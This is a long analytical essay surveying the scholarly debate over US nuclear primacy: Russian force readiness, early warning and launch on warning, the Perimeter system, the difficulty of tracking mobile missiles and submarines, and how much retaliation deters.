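Podvig disputed most of the evidence that Russia's forces were unready. On his website, he compared the decline in Russian forces since 1990 with the decline in American forces. The United States had cut its ICBMs from 1,000 to 500, its strategic bombers from 347 to 115, and its ballistic missile submarines from 33 to 14. He saw both countries' reductions as a retreat from Cold War levels.

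He also thought Lieber and Press had misread what the age of Russia's missiles meant. The Soviet Union first set service lives at seven to ten years and extended them as it gained experience. Missiles that had spent 25 years or more in their silos still flew successfully in tests. The new Topol-M had failed in only one of 15 flight tests. Russia's strategic bombers had also taken part in four major exercises in 2005.

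These corrections matter for the general picture of Russian decline, but they barely weaken the argument about surprise. A working missile is as vulnerable in its silo as a faulty one. Podvig himself pointed out that neither the Soviet nor the Russian military ever expected bombers to survive a first strike. His objections about patrols and early warning matter more, because they concern whether Russian weapons would still be on the ground, in known places, when the warheads arrived.

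Lieber and Press wrote that Russia's mobile missiles rarely patrol. Podvig cited some evidence that up to a quarter of them were supposed to be in the field during normal operations. He accepted that the true share might be lower but thought it "a stretch to assume" that it was zero. Lieber and Press replied that they had not claimed the missiles never patrolled. They said a few experts had told them in interviews that there were periods when none did.

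Experts with access to intelligence told Blair and Chen that at least one regiment of mobile missiles was usually in the field, often two and occasionally three. With nine missiles to a regiment, that means 9 to 27 out of 291. Blair and Chen would not rule out days when every launcher was in garrison, but they knew of no public evidence of any.

They put the number of Russian submarine patrols in 2005 at three, of unknown length. If each had lasted 78 days, which was typical in the 1980s, and none had overlapped, Russia would have had a submarine at sea for 234 days of the year and none for the other 131. The attacker would need its own forces ready to strike on a day when no submarines or mobile missiles were out, and would need to know that the day had come. Blair and Chen thought the idea of attacking just because such a chance arose, without any political quarrel, was an artefact of mathematical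 modelling. Lieber and Press's model doesn't strictly require such a day, since it also allows for a few launchers in the field that American satellites have already located. That allowance depends on how well the United States can search for them.

Podvig argued that the gap in Russia's early-warning radar network was smaller than it looked. Only missiles on carefully chosen paths to a limited set of targets could pass through it undetected, and missiles from the Pacific could not cover everything a first strike had to destroy. In his letter to Foreign Affairs, he called an attack that Russia would not notice until the warheads exploded "simply impossible". Lieber and Press partly conceded, acknowledging that Podvig had new information on where the radar at Mishelevka, in Siberia, pointed and that the gap might be narrower than they had believed. Blair and Chen also expected that Russia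 would detect an attack early if it involved so many missiles from so many directions.

It is therefore doubtful that Russia would have no warning at all, but much more plausible that it could not use the warning it had. Podvig argued that Russia would gain very little from a complete early-warning system, because detecting submarine launches would give its leaders little extra time to assess an attack. As Blair and Chen noticed, this is a reason to think that Russia would be hit before it could fire, whatever the state of its radars. Lieber and Press added that Podvig, in a draft article, had thought Russian leaders very unlikely to retaliate on warning alone, because they did not trust the system.

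### What an attacker could count on

Blair and Chen accepted that Russia would probably fail to launch in time, but they thought it would be "foolhardy" for American leaders to rely on this. They estimated the American lead at between a few seconds and a few minutes. Russia had built and repeatedly exercised a command system for launching on warning that let the General Staff in Moscow or an alternate command centre fire distant missiles directly. They argued that no cautious planner on either side could confidently predict which side would win the race.

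In *Nuclear Primacy Is a Fallacy* (2007), Steven Starr and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who wrote a book on nuclear command and control, similarly argued that no planner could count on avoiding retaliation. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies had carried the paper in Russian in May 2006.

The odds of a launch on warning matter more than the odds that one warhead will miss, because a launch could let many more missiles through. Suppose an attack would have a 98 percent chance of destroying every Russian silo missile if Russia didn't fire them first. If Russia had a 10 percent chance of firing them in time, the attack's chance of complete success would fall to about 88 percent. Most failures caused by a miss would leave only one or two missiles, but a launch on warning could save a large part of the silo force. An attacker who was prepared to lose a city or two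 might therefore accept the risk of a few misses but not a 10 percent risk of a launch on warning.

The same uncertainty has different implications for Russia. If a Russian leader believes that launch on warning will fail nine times out of ten, Russia has a poor deterrent by Cold War standards. Lieber and Press can therefore be right about Russia's deterrent even if no American planner could rely on a first strike.

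### Motive and opportunity

In his letter in Lantis and colleagues, Wirtz raised a difficulty that would remain even if American planners were certain of winning the race. The United States might have the opportunity to disarm Russia in peacetime, but it would have no political reason to take such a risk. A crisis might give it a reason, but would also lead both sides to alert their forces, which would remove the opportunity. He noted that Russia could greatly improve its chances of retaliating just by moving a few mobile missiles out of garrison or sending submarines to sea.

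Russia's planning fits this argument. According to Blair and Chen, the Soviet Union normally kept only 15 to 25 percent of its missile submarines at sea and planned to send out the rest in a crisis. They attributed the low activity after the Cold War partly to poor training and equipment, but mainly to the belief that an attack without a preceding crisis was implausible. Podvig described the same assumption in Soviet and Russian thinking. If Russia chose its peacetime posture on this basis, calculating the results of a strike against that posture measures a weakness that Russia accepted because it expected to have time to correct it.

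The attacker would also have to prepare without being detected. Lieber and Press's model included American bombers, whose nuclear weapons stay in storage at their bases in peacetime. Blair and Chen estimated that arming and readying the bombers would take at least 12 hours for the first aircraft and about three days for most of the force. Crews would have to assemble, tankers would have to move into position, submarines would have to reach their firing positions, and communications would increase. Russia would have to miss all of this during a crisis, when its intelligence services would be watching most closely. The United States could strike sooner without the bombers, but with fewer warheads.

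Lieber and Press had conceded much of this before Wirtz wrote. Lantis's letter quotes their statement that a strike on "an alerted Russian arsenal would still likely fail". On Podvig's website they agreed with him that an attack out of the blue was implausible, and said they could not imagine a quarrel with Russia in the near future serious enough for nuclear threats. Press told a sceptical reader that the calculation still mattered because a country that knows it is vulnerable in peacetime will feel pressure to keep more weapons on alert, or will hurry to disperse them when a crisis starts. Its opponent may take the dispersal for preparations to attack.

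They made two replies to Wirtz. The first was that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to surprise and trust that they will have time to prepare, and that Russia, which Germany caught unprepared in June 1941, was especially unlikely to do so. That prediction about Russia's behavior doesn't show that dispersal would fail. Their second reply was that in a few years, sending out a few submarines and mobile launchers might not be enough. Russian submarines went to sea so seldom that their crews were losing the skills they needed to evade American trackers, and the United States was getting better at finding both submarines and mobile launchers.

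Blair and Chen doubted this. They found American progress in locating hidden launchers unimpressive, judging from the public record, and expected simple countermeasures to work. But the argument about crews' skills does not depend on new sensors. A navy that plans to send most of its submarines to sea in a crisis needs crews that can operate them there, and crews learn this mainly by going on patrol.

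Wirtz's argument is strong, but it depends on Russia responding to the crisis. He acknowledged that surprise attacks occur and generally succeed, citing Israeli intelligence, which had excellent indications of the October 1973 attack but did very little with them. A government may also decide not to disperse its forces for fear of appearing to prepare for war.

The most dangerous time would come after a crisis had given the United States a reason to strike and before Russia had finished dispersing its mobile forces. Blair and Chen acknowledged that the temptation to strike would grow if Russia appeared about to disperse them, because the chance to disarm it would soon be gone. But they criticized Lieber and Press for treating dispersal as destabilizing. Once the launchers and submarines were out, Russia would have a force that could survive, and the crisis would be safer. On this account,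 the United States could have both a reason and an opportunity to strike, but perhaps only for hours or days.

### Attacks on the command system and Perimeter

Blair and Chen thought that one kind of first strike, which the model left out, could plausibly prevent Russian retaliation. If the United States killed Russia's leaders and cut their communications quickly enough, the missiles might survive with nobody able to order their launch. Blair had earlier reported that the Soviet military's classified simulations produced this result in the worst cases. Lieber and Press held that including such an attack would only have strengthened their conclusion.

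The Soviet Union had built Perimeter to deal with this danger. The discussion on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces includes a summary of Yarynich's account of how it works:

1. During a high-level alert, the national leadership sends a preliminary authorization to a radio command centre built to withstand a nuclear attack.
2. The crew prepares to launch special command missiles. These carry transmitters that radio launch orders to the missile silos.
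3. The crew sends the order only if it has the authorization, has lost all communication with the leadership, and has signals from several types of sensors that nuclear weapons have exploded.

According to Podvig, the command missiles transmit for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the ICBM bases. Designers also considered a version that would launch the command missiles automatically after a set time unless someone stopped the countdown. The Soviet Union did not adopt it because it might be impossible to stop the countdown after a false alarm. Perimeter is therefore semi-automatic, and Podvig distinguished it from the fully automatic "Dead Hand", which he believed had never entered service.

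Perimeter makes an attack on the leadership much less attractive, but it does not protect the missiles. Its launch order can reach only missiles that have survived, and in Lieber and Press's calculation none do. It also needs authorization, which the leadership would give during a high-level alert, so it might not be active in a surprise peacetime attack. It would be much more useful in a crisis, because Russia would probably have some dispersed missiles left to receive the order.

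Russia's Perimeter system cannot launch on warning, since it waits for nuclear explosions. It may be stabilizing. If Russia's leaders believe that retaliation will follow even if they are killed, they have less reason to fire in response to a radar signal that might be wrong. They can believe this only if they also expect enough of their missiles to survive.

### Russian early warning since 2006

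Russia's early-warning system was close to its low point when Lieber and Press wrote in 2006. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* explains that the breakup of the Soviet Union left several radars outside Russian territory, and that most of the satellites were at or near the end of their working lives. Russia spent heavily on rearmament as its economy recovered. The 2006 description of a neglected system is therefore out of date, although new equipment does not necessarily give Russia enough warning time.

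Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been the most persistent critic of the system's remaining weaknesses. In *A Route to Armageddon* (2022), he argued that Russia's space-based sensors still had severe technical shortfalls, and that these shortfalls and the growing firepower of American forces had together pushed Russia into a "Doomsday Posture".

Postol (2024) estimated that Russian radars would give about seven to eight minutes' warning of missiles launched from submarines, and that Russia's leaders had only a quarter to a third of the warning time available to American leaders. On Lieber and Press's timeline, the technical steps take at least seven minutes, which leaves at most about one minute for a decision. New radars of the same kind can close gaps in coverage, such as the one towards the Pacific, but they can add little to this warning time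 because a ground radar cannot detect a Trident missile until it rises above the horizon.

A satellite can detect a launch from the heat of the rocket engines. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and radar gives seven or eight minutes' warning, a satellite that saw the launch immediately would add another seven or eight at most. Podvig thought in 2006 that being able to detect submarine launches would not add much time. Yet even a few minutes matter when the whole sequence takes 10 to 15. Russia might just be able to launch with 15 minutes' warning, but almost certainly could not with eight. This premise therefore depends more on how far Russia has overcome the shortfalls in its satellites than on the gap in radar cover that received so much attention in 2006.

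Ukraine has also attacked Russian early-warning radars. Postol made his 2024 estimate after those attacks, and the stations he examined included the one at Orsk. A damaged radar could reopen a gap in one direction even as Russia improved the rest of the network. Postol's figures describe the position in June 2024, and Blair and Chen's count of three submarine patrols is from 2005, so neither reliably measures Russia's readiness in 2026.

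### Deterrence and false alarms

Launch on warning is a cheap way for a country with vulnerable forces to restore deterrence, because it needs no new missiles. The existing missiles don't have to survive an attack, since they would be launched before it arrived. The policy can deter an attack even if it isn't certain to work. A Cold War US government document, quoted by the National Security Archive (2019), said that US policy "must leave Soviet planners with strong uncertainty" about how the United States would respond. During debates in the Carter years, the physicist Richard Garwin thought launch on warning could strengthen deterrence. Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, attacked the idea in the Washington Post.

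Blair and Chen argued that for a very long time neither superpower had really trusted its ability to absorb a massive attack and then retaliate, mainly because its command system was vulnerable. American war plans also required destroying 70 to 90 percent of the Soviet targets in each category, which US forces could not do after losing many of their own weapons on the ground. Both countries came to prefer launch on warning. Blair and Chen concluded that MAD, in the sense of a plan to ride out an attack and then retaliate, had never been either country's operational policy. If so, Russia already depended on early warning well before 2006, but by then it had become less likely to launch its missiles before American warheads arrived.

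Launching on warning risks starting a nuclear war by mistake. NTI, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, explains that the US president could order ICBMs launched before Russian missiles arrived, about 30 minutes after they were fired, but that officials would spend much of that time confirming that an attack was under way. The president would not need anyone's agreement and could not recall the missiles if the alarm proved false. Russia's leaders would face the same decision with much less time. According to a 2015 Carnegie Endowment analysis, launch on warning is the riskiest way to respond because a decision made in minutes is vulnerable to small errors, malfunctions and provocations.

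Even a good early-warning system is dangerous. Suppose it produces one convincing false alarm every 20 years, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Over 1,000 years, 50 of the 51 alarms would be false. A government that launched whenever an alarm seemed convincing would almost certainly start a war by accident before it answered a real attack. Leaders can reduce this risk by ignoring alarms in quiet times, but in a crisis, when an attack is more plausible, they will be more likely to believe a false one. According to Lieber and Press, Podvig argued in his draft article that large improvements to Russia's early-warning network could raise the risk of catastrophe. This could happen, for example, if leaders who had learned to distrust the system began to act on its alarms.

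The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) proposed that the United States and Russia jointly give up launch on warning and stop practising it in exercises. It argued that this would not weaken deterrence because both countries' forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. Lieber and Press denied that Russia's forces could do so in peacetime. If they were right, Russia could safely accept the proposal only after making its forces harder to destroy before launch, most obviously by keeping more mobile missiles and submarines on patrol. Its leaders could then wait before deciding whether to launch, provided that the other side could not find those weapons.

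## Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Mobile launchers and submarines survive by hiding. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) calls mobile missiles the basis of deterrence in the newer nuclear states of Asia and the Middle East, and notes that Russia and China have also moved towards them. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the American political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green challenged most analysts' assumption that such weapons are safe.

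### From a sighting to a strike

To hit a hidden launcher, an attacker must first detect something, such as a vehicle on a forest road, and identify it as a missile launcher and not a fuel tanker or a decoy. It must then track the launcher as it moves. A satellite image may be enough for detection and identification but useless an hour later if the launcher has moved. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) attributes the survival of retaliatory forces largely to the difficulty of finding and tracking launchers long enough for weapons to reach them.

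A simple illustration shows why time matters so much. Suppose that a launcher drives at 50 km/h after its last sighting, in an unknown direction. It could be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time elapsed. If the attacker wants to be sure of destroying it, warheads have to cover the whole circle:

warheads needed ≈ (speed × time ÷ lethal radius)²

The table assumes each warhead destroys any launcher within 3 km. The last column also assumes the launcher is on a straight road with no junctions and could have driven in either direction.

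| Minutes since last sighting | Farthest distance driven | Warheads to cover open country | Warheads to cover one road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 km | 2 | 2 |
| 17 | 14 km | 22 | 5 |
| 30 | 25 km | 69 | 9 |
| 90 | 75 km | 625 | 25 |

The figures for open country are minimums. They only divide one area by another, but circles can't cover an area without overlapping, and some warheads will fail.

Mobile missiles are much easier to target when they keep to roads. In open country, the number of warheads needed to destroy one grows with the square of the time it has had to move, but along a single road the number grows only in proportion to that time. The Russian SS-25 mobile missile weighs more than 100 tons, so only certain roads can carry it, and it moves much more slowly off them. Steep ground beside a road may stop it from leaving. But each junction adds another stretch of road to cover,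 so a dense road network brings the number of warheads closer to that for open country.

Before the missile's flight, time also passes while someone recognizes the launcher in the data, decides to attack and gives a missile its new target. Long and Green cite a 1988 analysis which found that improved procedures could let the US Air Force retarget ten Minuteman missiles in just under 12 minutes. If the missiles then flew for 25 minutes, attacking each launcher would take about 106 warheads in open country, or 11 on a single road. Attacking ten launchers in open country would use more than three-quarters of the warheads now on US ballistic missiles.

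Even if an attacker could see a launcher at the moment of firing, the launcher would have 15 minutes to drive away before a missile from a nearby submarine arrived. Covering everywhere it could reach in that time would take 17 warheads in open country or five on a road. But a crew that doesn't know an attack is coming has no reason to drive off, so concealment depends partly on early warning. Without warning, parked launchers that the attacker has found are almost as vulnerable as launchers in garrison.

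A disarming strike also has to find every launcher. Blair and Chen estimated that Russia had 9 to 27 mobile missiles in the field on most days. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of tracking each one, independently of the others, it would have a 39 percent chance of tracking all nine and 6 percent of tracking all 27. Missiles of one regiment may travel close together, so finding one could reveal others and improve these odds, but the odds would still be far worse than against silos.

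### Soviet submarines

The best evidence that a state can find hidden weapons comes from tracking submarines. In deep water, changes in temperature and pressure bend sound waves back towards a certain depth, so noise at that depth can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones, the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), to exploit this. SOSUS gave American aircraft and attack submarines a rough area to search, but not a submarine's exact position.

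Geography helped too. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines that carried them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within reach of the United States. American submarines detected them there and followed them, sometimes for the rest of the patrol. Long and Green report at least three collisions in 1970 alone between American submarines and the Soviet submarines they were trailing. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a Belfer Center policy brief by Lieber and Press, claims that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

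Trailing solves the problem of time because the attacker's weapon is always close to its target. The trailing must be continuous, however, because a submarine that escaped and moved off at 10 km/h could be anywhere in about 180,000 square kilometres of sea a day later.

The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect its submarines in these "bastions", which were too shallow for sound to carry over long distances. In response, American submarines tried to detect the Deltas as they left port. Surface ships towed long, sensitive sonar arrays closer to the bastions than any SOSUS site, and the US Navy developed temporary microphone networks that it could lay at short notice. American submarines also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which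 would have revealed when and how Soviet submarines patrolled.

Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled that the navy could identify individual Soviet submarines and had attack submarines trailing those at sea. He felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines on very short notice. His account is good evidence that the submarines were less safe than civilian analysts thought. But Jeremiah did not claim that the navy could sink all of them at once, which a disarming strike would require. A submarine could have fired if the navy had lost track of it, or if its crew had learned of attacks on other submarines before being hit.

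Richard Garwin called it inconceivable that the United States could covertly trail a whole fleet for long, and he expected countermeasures to defeat any attempt. The record of the early 1970s is evidence against his first claim, but the bastions partly supported his second. Alvin Saperstein, in a letter answering Lieber and Press, argued from physics that no improvement in surveillance could prevent submarines deep in the ocean from retaliating. Physics does make it very hard to search an ocean for a quiet submarine, but the US Navy often avoided that search by finding relatively noisy submarines at a strait or outside a port. Saperstein's argument therefore applies only to submarines that have left port without being followed.

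### Soviet mobile missiles

The Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 missile in 1985 and developed a rail-mobile missile, the SS-24, around the same time. In July 1985 the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles vulnerable. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force.

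Radio signals were one way to find the missiles. A launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and at least one security vehicle, and their crews had to talk to one another and to headquarters. Several receivers that pick up the same signal can locate its source, although satellites alone could probably narrow this down only to an area several kilometres across. The content of a message could be more useful, because one decoded report could give an exact position if analysts had learned over the years which launch site a code name stood for.

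Long and Green think the United States had considerable success this way. They cite a Russian officer who, relying on Western press reports, wrote that in the 1980s intercepted radio messages had revealed the positions of the rail-mobile missiles. They also describe a planned stealthy drone that would have watched the launchers continuously from above the Soviet Union. The United States cancelled it after the Cold War ended, before it entered service.

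The evidence that the United States could find mobile missiles is weaker than the evidence that it could find submarines. The NSA removed two pages on its work against the missiles from the declassified history, so the public can't judge how well that work succeeded. The drone never flew a mission. The 50 to 75 percent success rate was only a requirement, and meeting it would still have fallen well short of primacy. A 75 percent success rate against the 291 mobile missiles in the 2006 calculation would leave about 73.

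Long and Green say they take no position on whether a US counterforce strike would have worked at any given time. They argue more broadly that analysts without access to secret programmes tend to underestimate them, and they cite an example from the 1950s. Most strategists at the RAND Corporation then believed that the United States didn't know where Soviet bomber bases were, but American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and spy planes and then satellites filled in the gaps. The example is a reason not to assume too easily that weapons are well hidden, but air bases, unlike mobile missiles and submarines, can't move after they are found.

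### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds

Sceptics usually cite the 1991 Gulf War. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers without a single confirmed kill. The China analyst James Mulvenon, among others, saw the failure as a sign that China could protect its missiles by making them mobile.

Long and Green consider the comparison misleading, for five reasons:

- US intelligence had made almost no study of the Scud force before the war and had not identified its launch sites and hiding places.
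- The Iraqis sent orders by landline and courier, so there were few radio signals to intercept.
- The coalition used aircraft with conventional weapons, which need a much more exact location than nuclear warheads do.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and hide.
- The Scuds carried conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, so the coalition was unwilling to run great risks to destroy them.

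The first and third reasons are convincing. A state planning to disarm a nuclear rival would study the rival's missile units for years beforehand. In the formula above, a conventional weapon with a lethal radius of 30 metres would need 10,000 times as many shots as a nuclear warhead with a lethal radius of 3 km.

The second reason also weakens Long and Green's argument, because it shows that an army can operate launchers almost without radio. They reply that a nuclear force operating this way would face serious drawbacks. Couriers are slow, landlines tie launchers to known places, and either may fail if a first strike kills the leadership. The state could let launcher crews fire on their own authority, but governments have been reluctant to do that with long-range weapons. However, crews can listen to broadcasts without replying, as submarine crews do. They would reveal much less than if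 they reported their positions, though headquarters would know less about where its weapons were.

Later wars also give mixed evidence. NATO had trouble destroying Serbian air defences in 1999 because the Serbs kept moving them. In 2006 Israel failed to stop Hezbollah's rocket fire from Lebanon, but Long and Green point out that on the first day Israel destroyed most of the longest-range rockets, which were the closest in size to nuclear missiles.

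### The argument from better sensors

In 2006 Lieber and Press relied mainly on Russian launchers being in garrison. Their later work gave more weight to finding launchers outside garrison. In an essay first published in 2013, they listed new reconnaissance technology, along with accuracy and smaller arsenals, as a cause of growing vulnerability. They added that nuclear weapons' wider margin for error also helps if a launcher has moved since it was last sighted. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, they argued that technology was undermining concealment as well as hardening.

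In *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), written for physicists, Lieber and Press argued that five trends are making mobile missiles and submarines easier to find. First, drones, undersea vehicles and hidden ground sensors now supplement satellites and manned aircraft. Second, these sensors collect more kinds of signal. Third, many can watch one place for a long time, whereas a satellite in low orbit soon passes out of view. Fourth, resolution has improved. The first American spy satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across, and commercial satellites can now make out objects one foot across. Fifth, images that once returned to Earth on film now arrive almost immediately.

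Persistent, fast surveillance matters most for mobile targets because it shortens the time since the last sighting. A sharper photograph of a launcher doesn't help much if it was taken an hour ago.

Lieber and Press tested their argument on North Korea. They used commercial mapping software to estimate how much of the country's road network the United States could monitor with radar satellites, drones flying outside North Korean airspace, and stealthy drones flying inside it. The satellites carry synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which makes images at night and through cloud. Lieber and Press estimated that these satellites could image the roads around North Korean missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that the drones could watch the entire road network continuously. They considered this an underestimate of US capabilities because they had left out optical satellites, ground sensors,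 and the satellites of US allies.

The drone result is much more useful to an attacker than the satellite result. A launcher could drive 75 km in 90 minutes, so satellites alone would leave an area too large for any sensible number of warheads to cover. Satellites could still help an attacker learn the habits of missile units and direct other sensors. The model's conclusion depends mostly on the drones, and therefore on the assumption that stealthy drones could operate over North Korea, which Lieber and Press thought probable.

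That assumption is harder to make about Russia or China. Russia is about 140 times the size of North Korea, and both countries have much stronger air defences than North Korea does. Long and Green suggested that the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone, might reach western and central China by avoiding the defences near the coast, but they also report that one crashed in Iran in 2011. A drone that crashes or is shot down during a crisis could alert the defender to the search.

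The model also measures whether a sensor can observe a road, which is necessary but not sufficient for detecting a launcher on it. The nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Inside Science, doubted that the United States could combine so much satellite data reliably and deliver it in time to act on it. American intelligence tried to solve this problem during the Iraq war by building a system that combined intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate callers in real time. Long and Green argue that it would work equally well on signals from missile units. But the insurgents in Iraq were using telephones, and a disciplined missile crew might transmit very little.

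North Korea has also become a harder target since 2017. It once had to carry its ICBMs on a few logging vehicles bought from China, but the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* reports that the country can now build large launchers itself. In August 2024, according to Arms Control Wonk's *KTSSMing Them Softly*, Kim Jong Un oversaw a ceremony for the delivery of 250 launchers for short-range nuclear-capable missiles. These missiles could not reach the United States, but an attacker who wanted to protect South Korea would have to find their launchers too.

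Lieber and Press claimed that hiding mobile forces was getting harder, especially for poor countries with small arsenals and rich enemies. But they wrote in 2018 that finding these forces "remains a major challenge", and Press repeated this in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* (2019) after adding artificial intelligence to the list of trends.

### Countermeasures and their costs

A state that fears that its nuclear forces will be found can build decoys, camouflage its launchers or keep them in tunnels, jam the attacker's radar, or keep its submarines in defended waters. In his doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, the physicist Thomas MacDonald found that several such measures that were cheap or already available could defeat tracking by radar satellites. He concluded that these satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

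Long and Green had objected that an earlier study of this kind, Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007), considered only satellite radar and left out drones, radio intercepts and ground sensors. An attacker would use all of these together, and a net that hides a launcher from one sensor may not hide it from another. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), MacDonald extended his analysis to several sensors working together. He still thought that other scholars vastly underestimated the difficulty of tracking, because they implicitly assumed that the defender would operate its launchers badly.

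Much of the dispute turns on that assumption. Every countermeasure has a cost, and some also give information away:

- **Decoys** make the attacker cover more targets. A convincing one has to look like a launcher to several kinds of sensor and move as a launcher does, which makes it expensive.
- **Tunnels** hide a launcher completely, but only at a fixed place. CSIS, a Washington research institute, used satellite images to map the new roads and other works around what it believes is an underground facility at a North Korean missile base.
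- **Shelters** hide which building holds a launcher. Radio Free Asia's *North Korean buildings near DMZ could be rocket infrastructure, experts say* (2026) identified 21 identical drive-through structures, each about 52 metres long, that may serve this purpose. Their identical design made them easy to recognize as a group.
- **Jamming** can blind a radar for a time, but it also tells the attacker that the defender has something to hide in that area, or that it expects an attack.
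- **Bastions** protect submarines with ships and aircraft that the navy then can't use elsewhere, and they tell the enemy which waters to search.

A countermeasure can work even if the attacker understands it perfectly. Gizmodo's *How to Hide a Nuclear Missile* recounts that in 1981 an American advisory panel considered moving the new MX missile among many shelters. Soviet planners would have known where every shelter was but not which ones held missiles. If one missile moved among 20 shelters, for example, an attacker would have to use up warheads destroying all 20. The countermeasure fails if the attacker learns how to tell a full shelter from an empty one.

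Peacetime habits are the greater weakness. Long and Green stress that an attacker has to watch missile units for a long time to learn where they go, which makes any routine dangerous. A state can keep some sites and routes unused until a crisis so that an attacker can't observe activity there, but its crews will then have less practice with them. Press notes that even the Soviet Union had trouble keeping its submarines safe, which is a reason to doubt that every nuclear state will operate its forces as well as MacDonald assumes.

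Neither side is likely to gain a permanent advantage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes how changes in the missiles prompt changes in the methods used to find them, and vice versa. Lieber and Press conceded that many countries could make their forces much more survivable, "given enough time and motivation". An attacker can therefore do best against a rival that has been slow to adapt, but can't know how long its advantage will last. It also has to judge that advantage without knowing how many launchers its intelligence has missed.

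The three great powers depend on concealment to different degrees. The United States has no mobile ICBMs and relies on its submarines, which carry more than half of its deployed warheads. Russia has both mobile missiles and submarines, and von Hippel wrote in *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017) that it was keeping a larger share of both in the field and at sea than a decade earlier. China's mobile missiles would be hard to track continuously, but Li did not think this guaranteed their survival against an arsenal as large as America's.

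## What a near-complete disarming capability is worth

A US attack on Russia or China could almost completely succeed and still leave a submarine or a few mobile launchers intact. Whether these surviving weapons matter depends partly on whether American leaders would strike if they expected to lose a few cities. It also depends on what they could gain without striking, since a rival that fears being almost disarmed might give way in a dispute. Critics of Lieber and Press doubted that the United States would ever use such an advantage or gain bargaining power from it.

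### How much retaliation deters

Sauer claimed in Lantis and colleagues that one invulnerable weapon is enough to deter. This is a form of minimum deterrence, the view that a state needs only a very small retaliatory force. He could hardly imagine an attack on vital American interests that would justify risking an assured nuclear response and the loss of one major city, so it made no difference to him whether Russia or China could retaliate with one weapon or a hundred. Wirtz set the threshold even lower. He thought retaliation did not have to be certain, because "even a remote possibility of retaliation" would deter almost every leader.

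Wirtz cited a 1986 estimate by Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel that 25 to 66 million people would die promptly if the Soviet Union retaliated with 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities to kill as many people as possible. That averages 250,000 to 660,000 deaths per warhead, and the first few, aimed at the largest cities, would kill more than the average. The same researchers estimated that a US attack on Soviet nuclear forces would kill or injure 25 to 54 million people, so an attacker that left 100 such warheads intact could suffer at least as badly as its victim.

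Russia could also retaliate without hitting American cities. Wirtz suggested that its leaders might hold back their remaining long-range missiles for fear of a second American attack, and instead fire hundreds of tactical nuclear weapons at US and allied bases, ports and command centres. Many bases in Japan and Europe are close to cities, so millions of people in allied countries could die. Small countries are especially exposed. The British prime minister Harold Macmillan told President Eisenhower in 1959 that eight bombs would finish the United Kingdom, according to Craig and Amadae's 2021 review of Lieber and Press's 2020 book, *The myth of the nuclear revolution*.

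Other critics argued that no foreseeable quarrel with Russia or China would be important enough for the United States to risk even a small retaliatory strike, so deterrence would survive however lopsided the forces became. This argument is persuasive about a strike in quiet times, but it depends on what people can foresee. In 2006 Lieber and Press could not imagine a quarrel with Russia serious enough for nuclear threats either, and in 2022 Russia made such threats over Ukraine.

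### What leaders have risked

Lieber and Press replied that governments have often risked more than a city, drawing mostly on the two world wars for evidence. Germany invaded France in 1914 and began a war in which more than two million Germans died. Russia and Britain could have stayed out, but they fought and suffered more than nine million and three million casualties respectively. In the Second World War, Germany attacked Poland, France and the Soviet Union and ended up occupied and divided. Britain refused to make peace after the fall of France and endured the Blitz. Japan attacked the United States, which had several times its population and economic output. Japan lost its empire, and American bombers burned more than 60 of its cities before the atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

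These are the losses the countries suffered, which are often very different from what their leaders expected. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 expecting to win within months. Japan's leaders hoped that early victories would persuade the United States to negotiate. Neither case shows a government knowingly trading its cities for a foreign policy goal. Craig and Amadae make a similar objection to the 2020 book's use of Melos and Carthage, arguing that the leaders of those cities might have chosen differently if they had known for certain that the cities would be destroyed. It is also much easier to foresee what a nuclear warhead would do to a city than how a long conventional war would end.

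Britain is a better case for Lieber and Press. British officials had expected German bombing to be far deadlier than it was, yet their government declared war in 1939 and fought on in 1940. But Britain was resisting a state that was conquering Europe. Its example shows that a government will accept terrible losses to avoid defeat, but it is weaker evidence that a government would accept them to disarm a rival.

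The other cases still matter, because they show how badly leaders can misjudge a risk. Retaliatory weapons deter only if the attacker expects them to survive. A president who wrongly believed that American intelligence had found every launcher would not be deterred by the one it had missed. Sauer's single weapon must therefore be invulnerable and known to be so, which is difficult to achieve while keeping the weapon's location secret.

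### The evidence from the 1950s

American war planning in the 1950s is more useful evidence, because US leaders kept the strategy of massive retaliation even though they knew the Soviet Union might be able to strike back. According to Lieber and Press, the chance that one or two bombs might get through was not enough to make them abandon it. They did so only when they concluded that part of the Soviet force would survive and destroy several American cities.

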